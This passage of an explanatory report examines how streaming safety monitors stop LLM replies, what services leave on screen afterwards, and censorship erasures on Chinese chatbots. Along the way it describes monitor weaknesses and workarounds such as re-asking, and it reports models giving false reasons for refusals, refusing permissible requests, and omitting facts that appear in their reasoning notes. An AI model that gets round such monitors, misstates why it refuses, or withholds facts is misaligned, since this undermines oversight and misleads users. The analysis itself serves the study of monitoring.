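Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the reply ends. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple rule called CRC Monitor, named after the statistical method conformal risk control. The rule raises an alarm at the first step where the safety score falls below a fixed threshold λ. The paper's contribution is its method for choosing λ.

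Suppose a service will accept false alarms on at most a share ε of harmless replies. It collects n replies known to be harmless and measures the share R(λ) on which a given threshold would raise an alarm. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1/(n + 1) is a safety margin, because a threshold can do well on a small sample by luck. With 999 harmless replies and a limit of 1%, the threshold may raise at most 9 false alarms. With a limit of 0.1%, it may raise none, and no threshold can meet that limit with fewer than 999 replies. The guarantee holds on average, and only if later replies resemble the sample. A service whose users start asking about other things would have to collect a new sample.

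The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the monitor catches many harmful replies. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives figures for a false-alarm limit of 20%, which would drive users away if a service really stopped one in five harmless replies. On FineHarm, CRC Monitor detected almost 99.5% of harmful replies after about 14% of the text. On a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers, it detected only 32%. A more complex rule called e-valuator detected 54% of those, but typically much later. Schirmer and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the datasets to the scores. Those for FineHarm came from a model trained on FineHarm, while those for the conversations came from a general classifier that hadn't been trained to judge unfinished ones.

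Monitors also make correct stops later when they are allowed fewer false alarms. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) compares monitors at the same false-alarm rates, again on the 813 unsafe replies. When the permitted rate fell from 5% to 1%, the median delay of Qwen3Guard-Stream rose from 7 tokens to 17, or from about 5 words to 13. The delay of ToRA, a newer monitor for models that people run on their own computers, rose from 5 tokens to 8.3. At the 1% limit, Qwen3Guard-Stream's exact-hit rate was 43.3%, half of what its developers reported with its normal settings, although the two tests may not have counted hits the same way. A service that wants fewer false stops therefore has to show more harmful text before stopping, miss more of it, or find a better monitor.

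### Most cut replies may be harmless

Error rates on test sets full of alarming material are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use. Anthropic has published figures from real traffic for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is only 19 conversations, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a successor on real traffic without letting it act, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

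Several changes probably helped. The new system evaluates the prompt and reply together, whereas the original evaluated the reply alone. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, so a single doubtful judgement no longer ends a reply. In training, the developers also averaged the first classifier's scores over a run of tokens, so that one odd token wouldn't count as harm.

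Both figures only approximate the rate of false stops. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, and both systems also check the prompt, so some refusals would have come before the first token. The figures also cover only one kind of danger, and a service that also screens for violence, self-harm and sexual content has more chances to be wrong.

Even a low rate produces many wrong cuts when harmful replies are rare. Take a million replies of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor that stops 95% of harmful replies and 0.1% of harmless ones. All these numbers are illustrative. The monitor correctly stops 95 of the 100 harmful replies. It also stops 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. So about 91% of the cut replies were harmless. In general, if h is the share of replies that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor stops, and f its false-stop rate, the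 harmless share of cut replies is

f(1 − h) / (f(1 − h) + dh)

The next table varies h and f, keeps d at 95%, and is just as illustrative.

| Harmful replies | False-stop rate | Correct cuts per million | Wrong cuts per million | Cut replies that were harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 95 | 23,000 | 99.6% |
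| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

On FineHarm, the largest SCM wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies. Of the replies it flagged, 97% were harmful, but 44% of the replies in that test set are harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 replies were harmful, the same error rates would mean that fewer than 1% of its cuts were correct. It would probably make fewer mistakes in ordinary use, where most people ask about harmless things. For half of its cuts to be correct at that level of harm, it would have to wrongly stop fewer than about 1 in 10,500 harmless replies. With CRC Monitor's method, a service would need more than 10,000 harmless replies to set a threshold that strict.

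A company can still reasonably accept interrupting 1,000 harmless answers if the 95 correct cuts keep people from getting help with a weapon, and 99.9% of harmless replies still go through. But a cut doesn't necessarily mean that the reply was dangerous. In the first example, a notice saying that the service removed dangerous content would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

### What the remaining text tells the reader

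None of these tests scores the fragment left after the cut. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses a typical rule and counts a reply as flagged if the monitor triggers at any point. A false stop before the "yes" in the paracetamol answer therefore counts the same as one just before the exception.

Some researchers measure timing, but only for harmful replies. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over correct alarms, and Kavumba and colleagues use a timing set that contains no harmless replies. Both treat an earlier stop as better, or at least no worse, which makes sense if the only concern is how much harmful text gets out. But harmless replies contain no such text, and the published error rates don't show where false stops occur within them.

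Researchers could test this by running an existing monitor on harmless answers that make a claim and later give an exception to it, recording each false stop, and asking readers what they would conclude from the text before it. FineHarm would be a poor source of such answers, because its filter probably removed many of them.

The tests also do not cover how a user or a model would continue after a reply is cut off. Each FineHarm example has one prompt and one reply, so there are no later turns. The conversations that Schirmer and colleagues used do have later turns, but the people and the model wrote them without interruption. If a monitor raises an alarm in the third turn, the fourth still follows from the complete third reply.

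## What deployed services leave on the screen and in the record

Companies that sell access to language models publish rules for what happens when a monitor stops a reply. These rules are good evidence of what a company has built and what it tells developers to do, but not of whether developers follow the advice or what users conclude from the text left after a stop. Companies change the rules often, so those of autumn 2026 may not last.

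Anyone who relies on a stopped reply needs to know whether the service shows text before checking it, what remains after the stop, who explains the stop, and what the application should send to the model on the next turn. The table covers these points for several services that produce text, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives developers access to models from several companies. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes Bedrock's filters. The table also includes a filter that developers can attach to a model's stream, which Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* explains.

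| Service and mode | Text on screen before the check? | What remains after a stop | Who explains it | What goes into the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, no fallback model | Unstated, but text can arrive before the stop | The fragment, unless the application deletes it | The developer | A record without the offending turn, or with a reworded one |
| Claude API with fallback, streaming | Unstated, but text can arrive before the stop | The fragment and the second model's continuation | The developer, with the help of a marker in the reply | Both models' text and the marker |
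| Claude API with fallback, no streaming | No | The second model's reply | The developer, with the help of the marker | That reply and the marker |
| Microsoft, default filter | No | The chunks that passed | The developer | Left to the developer |
| Microsoft, asynchronous filter | Yes | Everything sent so far, unless the application deletes it | The developer | Left to the developer |
| Amazon Bedrock, default mode | No | The chunks that passed | The developer | Left to the developer |
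| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous mode | Yes | Everything sent so far | The developer | Left to the developer |
| Alibaba Cloud's filter | Sometimes | The harmless text, or a preset response | The developer | Left to the developer |
| Gemini API | Unstated | Any pieces sent earlier; the blocked piece is empty | The developer | Left to the developer |
| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, until a classifier pauses the stream | A notice, and possibly the earlier text | OpenAI | A narrower request, if the user tries again |

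### After a stop on Claude

When a monitor stops a reply on Anthropic's API, the service adds no message to the text, and Anthropic advises developers to write their own. They can also show the explanation that comes with the stop reason, which names one of five policy categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic notes that harmless work can also trigger a stop in every category except reasoning extraction. Sometimes the category and the explanation are both empty, and the developer can tell the user only that a safety check stopped the reply.

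Developers should discard the partial output, but this advice is unclear about whether to delete it from the screen, the conversation record or both. If the application deletes the fragment only from the record, the user can still read an answer that the model can no longer access. If it deletes the fragment only from the screen, the model may build on text that the user can no longer see. Deleting it from both keeps them consistent, although the user may remember what they read.

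The application also has to change the rest of the record before the conversation can go on. It can remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, the refusals will continue. This is probably because the classifiers process the whole conversation, which still contains the triggering turn.

Anthropic's sample code takes the most drastic option and empties the list of messages. The user may still see the earlier conversation on the screen, but the model will receive none of it with the next question. If the user asks about "the second option you mentioned", the model can only guess or admit that it doesn't know. Removing a single turn loses less context, but the application has to work out which turn to remove, because the refusal gives a policy category and doesn't identify the turn.

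### Handing the reply to a second model

Clearing the conversation is hard on the user, and Anthropic now recommends having a fallback model answer instead of only resetting. The developer turns this on in the request. If a classifier stops the first model, the server tries the model Anthropic recommends for that policy category, or up to three models the developer has listed, in order. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a weaker model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one isn't. Overloads and server errors don't trigger the switch. If every model declines, the application receives the last refusal.

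If a reply is streaming when the first model stops, the server closes the text in progress and inserts a marker called a fallback block, which records which model stopped, which one takes over, and the policy category. The second model then continues from the partial text, without access to the first model's internal notes. Everything the application has already received remains valid.

Without streaming, nobody has read the partial output yet. The server leaves it out of the response, and the second model answers without seeing it. The marker comes first in the response, so the first model appears to have written nothing. Only the usage data, which list the tokens for each attempt, show that it did write something.

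Streaming can change the answer when a second model takes over. Suppose a monitor stops the reply about paracetamol after sentence 7. If the reply is streaming, the second model starts from a "yes" and five sentences about doses and timing. It may go on to mention the exception, but it can't put it before the "yes". The first model may have planned the exception in its notes, but the second model doesn't receive them. Without streaming, the second model can open with the exception. Whether a user reads the warning before or after the "yes" can therefore depend on streaming, which developers usually choose for speed.

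Developers can also have Anthropic's software kit retry from their own computers by sending the original request to a second model and adding the output to the open stream. If the second model starts its answer from the beginning, the user will see a partial answer followed by a complete one.

### What the next request should contain

After a handover in the middle of a reply, the application removes some parts of the reply before sending it back on the next turn. Anthropic lists these parts by type.

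| Part of the reply | On the next turn |
|---|---|
| The marker | Keep it exactly where it was |
| Text from either model | Keep |
| Internal notes from before the last marker | Drop |
| Calls to the application's own tools from before the last marker | Drop |
| Calls to tools on Anthropic's servers from before the last marker | Keep if the result is there, otherwise drop |
| Everything after the last marker | Keep |

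The marker has to stay in place because the API uses its position to check the notes on either side of it. Anthropic gives no reason for dropping the application's tool calls, but the second model never received them, and the first model may have been stopped before it finished writing them. If the application has already run one of these calls, dropping it leaves no record of something that happened, such as an email being sent.

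A handover also affects later turns, even if nothing goes wrong in them. For about an hour, requests in the same conversation go straight to the second model if they allow fallback, so that the developer doesn't pay for attempts that would probably fail. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. The server identifies the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from the earlier messages, and doesn't store the messages for this purpose.

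The later replies contain no marker, because no model declined those requests. An application that looks only for markers will credit these replies to the model it requested, although a different one wrote them. The response's model field contains the correct name. Sticky routing isn't guaranteed, so the first model may answer again at any point. A user could then notice the quality or tone change from one turn to the next for no obvious reason.

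### Discarding a fragment or continuing from it

Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output, but the same page describes a second model that continues from it. The final stop reason shows which rule applies. If the second model finishes the reply, the stop reason is a normal one, and the application keeps the text from both models. If every model declines, the stop reason is "refusal", and the application discards all the text.

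That specifies what the software should do, but not why the same fragment is fit to keep in one case and not in the other. One reason may be that a fragment can mislead if it is left unfinished, but a second model that finishes it may add the missing exceptions. Another may be that the user of a streaming service has already read the fragment, so a fresh answer might contradict or repeat it. This would also explain why the server drops the fragment when it isn't streaming.

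Neither reason depends on whether the fragment is dangerous. If the monitor was right, continuing leaves harmful text on the screen and gives a second model that text to build on. The second model has its own safeguards and can change direction, but it can't remove what is already there. If the monitor was wrong, discarding the fragment throws away a good answer. When harmful replies are rare, most stops are probably false alarms, so continuing helps more people than it endangers, though the few dangerous cases may matter more. The service can't treat the two cases differently when it cuts off the reply, because the monitor has flagged both as harmful.

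When two models write parts of the same reply, an application that displays only one name also creates a small honesty problem, because it credits part of the reply to the wrong model. The first message in the stream gives the name of the model the application requested. Anthropic tells developers to look for the second model's name in the marker and the final usage data.

### Notices in the Claude apps

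Developers have to explain stops in their own applications, but Anthropic explains them in its apps. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes what users see with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In most of the covered areas, the app switches by default to a less capable model when a classifier flags a request. For example, it switches from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 for sensitive questions about virology. A notice explains the switch, and a label shows which model answered. If a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, the app blocks the request instead of switching models.

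According to the help page, the app runs the blocked request again on the second model. It is unclear from the page whether any partial answer from the first model stays above the new one. If it does, the user may read two partly different answers under a label that applies only to the second.

The second model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same safeguards again because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. The classifiers also check files, search results, the app's memory and material from connected services, so editing the request may not help if one of those was the cause.

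Users who don't want to be moved to a weaker model without being asked can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses instead, and they can edit the message or send it to the other model themselves.

### Checking text before or after the user sees it

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two filters that developers can choose between when using OpenAI's models on its cloud service. The default filter collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. If a chunk breaks the policy, the user doesn't see it but has already received the earlier chunks. The resulting fragment ends at a chunk boundary rather than at the word that triggered the filter.

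Microsoft's filter releases a chunk of text once it finds nothing forbidden in it, whereas an edit automaton would hold the text back until it could stand alone. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter checks replies by default for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm of at least medium severity, and for protected text and code. A chunk with the "yes" about paracetamol would pass whether or not the chunk with the exception did.

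The asynchronous filter sends text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft promises that the filter will flag a violation within about 1,000 characters of where it occurs. That is 250 tokens, or nearly 190 words, by OpenAI's rule of thumb, so a short answer could be on the screen in full before the filter flags it. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the reply streams until the filter reports protected text and ends it. The report covers characters 65 to 1,056 as a single block and doesn't show which line triggered it.

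Microsoft recommends that applications remove flagged text from the screen, but removing only the flagged part can leave a misleading answer. Suppose the filter flags the end of the paracetamol answer because it mentions an overdose. Deleting only that part removes the warning and keeps the "yes". Deleting the whole answer avoids this, at least for users who haven't read it yet.

In another of Microsoft's examples, the finish reason "stop" arrives before the asynchronous filter's last report. An application that acts on the reply as soon as it receives "stop" may therefore use text that the filter hasn't finished checking. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous filter for internal tools and creative writing, and the default filter for applications that can't remove text afterwards, such as customer chatbots in regulated industries.

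Amazon Bedrock offers a similar choice. Its default mode scans one or more chunks before sending them. Its asynchronous mode sends chunks right away and blocks later ones once it finds inappropriate content. AWS warns that the chunks already sent may contain such content but doesn't say to remove them. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, probably because the masking has to happen before the text is shown.

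When its filter finds a threat in a reply, Alibaba Cloud tells developers to stop the model and either remove any harmful text from the screen or replace it with a preset response. The filter checks replies in segments, using either separate fixed-length blocks or a sliding window. For example, a 200-character window that moves forward by 50 checks 50 new characters each time, along with the previous 150 for context.

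The same guide describes a check before the text appears, but a segment can look harmless until the next one changes its meaning, and an application may also show text early to save time. Users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek have described answers that disappeared in front of them.

Replacing a cut-off reply with a preset message keeps users from mistaking half an answer for a whole one, but it can mislead them if the message appears to be the model's own words. If the application also stores the message in the conversation record as the model's reply, the model will receive it in later turns as something it wrote, and may explain or defend it when the user asks about it.

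### Empty content on Gemini

Google's Gemini models have some filters that developers can't turn off, such as the one for child sexual abuse material, and others that they can adjust. Google's *Safety and content filters* states that the adjustable ones, which cover subjects such as harassment and dangerous content, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. These filters may therefore never stop a reply in many applications unless the developer has turned them on.

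The API gives a different finish reason for each kind of stop. "STOP" means a normal ending and "MAX_TOKENS" a length limit, while "SAFETY" comes from an adjustable filter, "SPII" from a filter for sensitive personal information, and "RECITATION" from a filter for text repeated from a source. Developers can use these to tell users why a reply stopped more accurately than a general reference to policy would. For example, a notice can explain that a reply ended because it resembled a published text, so the user doesn't assume the question was dangerous.

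The guide describes a filter blocking the response, but Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the technical reference for the same API, defines "SAFETY" as the model stopping because the content might break a policy. A developer who based a notice on the second definition would tell users that the model had decided to stop. Anthropic's wording could lead to the same mistake.

When a filter blocks a response, it empties the content field and gives the model no feedback. This also happens in streaming, but an empty final piece doesn't remove the pieces that arrived before it. In *'finish_reason': 'SAFETY'*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the time of Gemini 1.5, a developer complains that generated documents break off in the middle and asks what to show the user. A forum user replies that Google's own Gemini app erases the whole response and tells the user that it can't answer. The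 reply adds that developers could instead leave the text and say that they can't continue, or remove it and start again with another prompt or model. This is only one person's account of an older version of the app, but it illustrates how the API leaves the display to developers, so the same stop can look like a refusal in one application and a broken document in another.

### OpenAI's pause for a second check

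Some services can pause a reply and check it before deciding whether to stop it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the service pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the service blocks the rest of the reply. Otherwise, the stream resumes.

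A false alarm from the first classifier therefore delays the answer but doesn't cut it off. Unlike with FreoStream, no further text reaches the user while the second check runs. The second check can still be wrong. On deliberately difficult test cases, the monitoring system as a whole caught 89.7% of the risky outputs in biology and 79.8% of those in cybersecurity. These figures don't measure how often it stopped harmless answers. OpenAI acknowledges that the cybersecurity safeguards of its strongest GPT-5.6 model can get in the way of harmless users, and offers them a retry on a less capable model.

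While the check ran, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, saw a notice that it could take extra time. If the check failed, they saw "This content can't be shown". OpenAI's help page explained that neither notice meant the user had broken a rule, but users who read only the notices wouldn't have known that. Some older versions displayed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which sounds more like an accusation. OpenAI promised that the retry button would never switch models silently, while the Claude apps switch by default and then tell the user.

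OpenAI could also temporarily check every request from an account that had made many risky-looking ones, including requests about unrelated subjects. A harmless answer may then pause midway more because of requests in earlier conversations than because of its own content. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a later version of the help page, advises people to narrow a blocked request and leave out unnecessary detail. It doesn't say what happens to text already on the screen.

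For developers, OpenAI has several ways to signal a stop:

- For some users whom it suspects of breaking its rules, OpenAI delays the stream until it has checked the reply. If the check fails, no text appears, so there is no fragment to misunderstand.
- The finish reason "content_filter" means that OpenAI left out content after a filter flagged it.
- For organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that an error can arrive in the middle of a stream.

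An application that handles only the finish reason could mistake the error for a network fault and automatically request the rest of the text. On Claude, where a stop counts as a success, an application is more likely to make the opposite mistake and treat the partial text as complete. Such misreadings have caused failures in agent software.

### Who pays for unfinished text

When a monitor stops a reply midway, Anthropic charges for the input and for the output it has already streamed. If the stop comes before any output, Anthropic charges only in the biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction categories. It chose these because its measurements showed few false positives there as of September 2026. This suggests false positives are more common in cybersecurity and the general category, though Anthropic doesn't give the rates.

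The exemption ends once the reply has begun, so a developer pays for the fragment even if the stop was a mistake and even though Anthropic advises discarding the fragment. With a fallback model, the developer pays for both attempts. Without streaming, that includes text the server never sends. For most of its models, Anthropic credits the developer for part of the extra cost, because the second model has to process the earlier conversation again.

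In both modes, Microsoft charges for the prompt and for the reply generated before the filter stopped it. In the default mode, this may include text the filter held back. Charges like these give developers a small reason to keep fragments, especially long ones, that they would do better to delete.

### Speech and actions that a service can't take back

An application can delete text from a screen but cannot take back speech that a listener has already heard. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes voice models that listen and speak at the same time while a safety system checks both sides of the conversation. When the system detects something potentially unsafe, it can redirect the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of support as text or, in more serious cases, end the conversation.

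Steering the reply or adding a spoken message can supply information that would be lost if the reply were simply cut off. But a standard message, like a standard written notice, isn't specific to what was cut. A listener who heard "yes" and then a general safety warning wouldn't know that the answer was missing an exception.

Actions are harder still to take back. GPT-6 Astra can work on long tasks with tools, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions and stops behaviour that looks unauthorised. The monitor checks whether the model has understood its instructions, for example before the model deletes files or sends sensitive data, rather than looking for dangerous text. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor may pause the task and ask the user to review the action. On the API, the task stops.

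OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users can review the monitor's findings, compare them with what they wanted and what the model has done, and sometimes let the task continue. The monitor stays on and may pause the task again. This is one of the few cases where someone affected by a false stop gets both a reason and a way to undo it. On mobile devices, and for customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, the chat may end without a detailed explanation or any way to resume it.

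OpenAI's documents differ on how much the monitor covers. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI writes that it added the monitor to all use of tools by outside customers. But according to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor does not cover requests through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text. Through the other, the Responses API, the monitor can stop a conversation only if the application preserves the conversation's context in one of three ways. Otherwise it can send an alert, but the task continues.

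The monitor runs alongside the model, so an action can finish before the monitor stops the task, and stopping the request doesn't undo that action. OpenAI tells developers that after a stop they should start no further actions, avoid automatic retries, keep the tool calls and other records, and have someone compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

Anthropic gives nearly the opposite advice for refusals, telling developers to discard the output and try another model. The difference makes sense because deleting half a paragraph is usually harmless, but a half-finished task is hard to repair without a record of it. An agent's reply can contain both text and actions, so an application that leaves the text out of the model's next turn should keep a separate log for people to inspect. OpenAI's alerts can't replace that log, because an alert that reports a successful pause confirms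 only that the service registered the block. Developers still have to check their own records to find out whether the agent stopped.

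## What users saw and how they judge it: field reports and experiments

In January 2025, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and new users soon noticed that some of its answers disappeared. Meyer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* that, when asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to show text about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed the notice "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The app also replaced several paragraphs about the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with the same notice.

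Journalists have described in detail how DeepSeek retracts answers. These retractions are political censorship, which has a different purpose from a filter against weapons advice, but users see much the same thing when either kind of filter retracts an answer.

### Answers that vanished

Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested DeepSeek's app in English and Chinese for the German broadcaster DW. Asked in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the chatbot produced a 662-word analysis, which the app deleted seconds later. Long answers about Tibet and the camps in Xinjiang disappeared about two seconds after they were complete. Users can read an answer as it streams, but 662 words take nearly three minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so most people would have read only part of it. The app had less to delete in Chinese, because the chatbot mostly refused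 or repeated the government's position from the start.

For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders put the same set of over 100 prompts, on about 30 topics, to DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots, Ernie and Qwen. When it asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, the names of several scientists appeared, but the whole text vanished at the letters "Liu", apparently the start of Liu Xiaobo, the human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010. An answer comparing the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also vanished. Unlike Li, the group found that the language of the question made little difference. The app may have changed between the two tests, or the questions may have been too different to compare.

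The erasures continued after the first wave of publicity. In August 2025, MRC Free Speech America, an American advocacy group, asked DeepSeek's app about a protest in China earlier that month. According to the group's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025), the app showed a long answer with a timeline of events and then replaced it with the familiar notice. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) reports that testers asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China on 17 November 2026, and that text twice appeared and then disappeared.

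The DeepSeek app might erase its answer to a question on one occasion and leave it up on another, according to NBC News' *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*, so asking again sometimes helps. Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, a repost of a press article, describes a prompt about secretly funding protests in Tibet. The answer mostly urged the user not to break Chinese law, yet the app replaced it with a notice as soon as it was complete. When the journalists entered the same prompt in a new chat, they got a full answer that stayed on the screen.

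### How often it happens

These reports show that the erasures happened, but not how often. Reporters pick questions that are likely to cause trouble, and users share the answers that vanish, not the many that stay. Reporters Without Borders gives the number of prompts but not the number of erasures.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) systematically audited DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, Doubao and Baidu-Chat in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship, then asked every service each question five times in English, five in Simplified Chinese and five in Traditional Chinese. A program typed the questions into the websites as a person would. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service to compare the text that arrived with the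 text that stayed on the screen.

DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 questions at least once. It made 230 blocks in total, and in 62.2% of them it had already sent part of the answer. These partly sent answers made up about 12% of its 1,200 chats. The questions were chosen to provoke censorship, so the share in ordinary use is probably far lower.

On average, DeepSeek's blocked answers were nearly as long as its complete ones, which fits the press reports of long answers that vanished at the end. Blocking this late gives readers time to see most of an answer before it disappears. The Streaming Content Monitor, by contrast, usually stopped harmful replies early.

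The audit also helps explain why asking again can work. When a service blocked a question before answering it, it nearly always did so in all five runs. Blocks during the answer were much less consistent. Across the five services, 349 questions led to a block during the answer at least once, but only 29 did so every time. The question is the same in each run but the model's wording can vary, so a filter that checks the answer may not always trigger. "Who is the leader of China?" reliably led to a block on DeepSeek because the answer has to contain Xi's name.

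Web searches may also have led to more blocking. The service blocked 73.5% of answers partway when DeepSeek completed a search first, compared with 11.7% when DeepSeek skipped the search. The search results may have put sensitive material into the answers, but DeepSeek may also have searched mainly when the question was sensitive.

### The app and the downloadable model

DeepSeek also publishes its models, so people can run them without the company's app. Meyer tried a small version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, on a laptop. It answered the questions about Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs, which suggests that the service around the model erases the answers. But the small version was a different model that DeepSeek had trained to incorporate some of R1's knowledge, so the comparison is imperfect.

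*R1dacted* (2025) reports that the full R1 also censors when people run it themselves. Removing the filter therefore doesn't guarantee an honest answer, since training can put censorship into the model itself. The researchers also collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. V3 refused only 0.48% outright, and answered another 12.92% with a stock reply that favoured China and didn't accurately answer the question.

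Missing facts are harder to notice than a disappearing answer, because an answer that reads smoothly gives the reader no reason to look elsewhere. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's reasoning notes with its final answers and reports that the answers left out facts that the notes contained. Only 12 of the 646 sensitive topics led to an error or an empty reply.

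### Whether the remaining text misleads

When DeepSeek's app erases an answer, it removes true information but leaves no fragment that could mislead the user. If the service had instead stopped the list of Nobel laureates before "Liu" and left it up, the user would have seen a list of scientists with the Peace Prize winner missing.

Erasing an answer could also mislead users. Newspapers usually withdraw an article because it was wrong, so users might assume that a withdrawn answer was false too. Nobody in these reports tested whether they do.

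Baidu-Chat sends the whole answer to the browser but displays only part of it, sometimes just a word or two, with no explicit error message. In slides about their audit, Ablove and colleagues give an example about the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's political campaign of the 1960s and 1970s. The visible part is a single sentence about China's change from a traditional, agricultural society to a modern, industrial one. The hidden part describes a campaign to seize power, ideological education in schools, and Mao's rise to absolute ruler. The visible sentence reads like a short, complete and rather flattering answer. The theory of monitors predicts this kind of half-truth, but in this case Baidu's service already had the rest of the text and didn't display it.

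### Whether the notice gives the real reason

"Beyond my current scope" can mean that the chatbot can't answer or that it isn't allowed to. The first meaning is plainly false if the answer was just on the screen. The second is closer to the truth, but the notice leaves out who set the limit and why. Futurism's *I'm Sorry Dave* quotes another DeepSeek message, which a user received after asking about criticisms of the Chinese government: "Sorry, I'm not sure how to approach this type of question yet." This wording is harder to defend because it implies that the chatbot hasn't yet learned how to answer, when in fact the subject is forbidden.

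Some notices give a technical cause. After Qwen had sent a complete answer about who leads China, its website replaced the answer with an error message. According to Ablove and colleagues, the message began with "There was an issue connecting to Qwen2.5-Max", followed by a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. The warning was roughly right, but a user who read only the opening would have blamed the network and tried again.

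Models can also give doubtful reasons for refusing when no reply is cut off. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues. In the first round, GPT-4.1 refused 166 times and cited the text's length in 103 of these cases, although it reproduced many longer articles. Shortening the text sometimes worked, but in other cases the model cited length again. It also cited copyright, even though Wikipedia's licence allows copying with attribution. DeepSeek's service sometimes returned an invalid-request error for correctly formatted requests.

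Dai and colleagues tested models through the developer API, not the chat apps, and studied the models' own refusals rather than replies that a monitor had stopped. Still, their results are a reason not to have the model explain a stop afterwards. If it gives doubtful reasons for its own refusals, it is unlikely to do better at explaining a separate program's decision.

Over the summer of 2025, they also saw changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more articles related to Israel in August, and GPT-5 began refusing some on medication abortion in early September. A user who got an answer in July and a refusal in September could not have found out what had changed.

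### Whose words the user is reading

DeepSeek's notice contains an apology and the word "my", so it reads like part of the conversation. When Doubao's service stops an answer, it adds "Sorry, I can't answer your question" to the end of the text, where it looks like the model's own last sentence. It also briefly shows a separate pop-up suggesting a change of subject.

Ablove and colleagues needed the network traffic to work out what had happened on DeepSeek, because the screen looks the same whether the service rejects a question before the model writes anything, the model itself refuses, or an answer is erased. Journalists at Hong Kong Free Press, whose report Global Voices republished in edited form as *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025), got the "current scope" notice when they asked about Tiananmen Square and didn't mention any text before it. We can't tell from their account alone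 whether the model or a filter was responsible.

Researchers can sometimes make a good guess about whether a filter outside the model stepped in. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) treats errors and fixed, handwritten messages as signs of such a filter, because a model's own refusals usually vary in wording. Ordinary users see one notice at a time, so they can't make this comparison. Even the reporters describe the erasures as something the chatbot does to itself. Li's article has a section on "self-censorship", and Reporters Without Borders writes of "live self-erasure".

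If the model refused, the user might get an answer by rewording the question or explaining its purpose. If a filter reacted to a name in the answer, explaining the purpose won't help, but asking the same question again might. Users who mistake the filter's cutoff for the chatbot changing its mind may also trust its other answers less, even though the model had answered the question.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their own models

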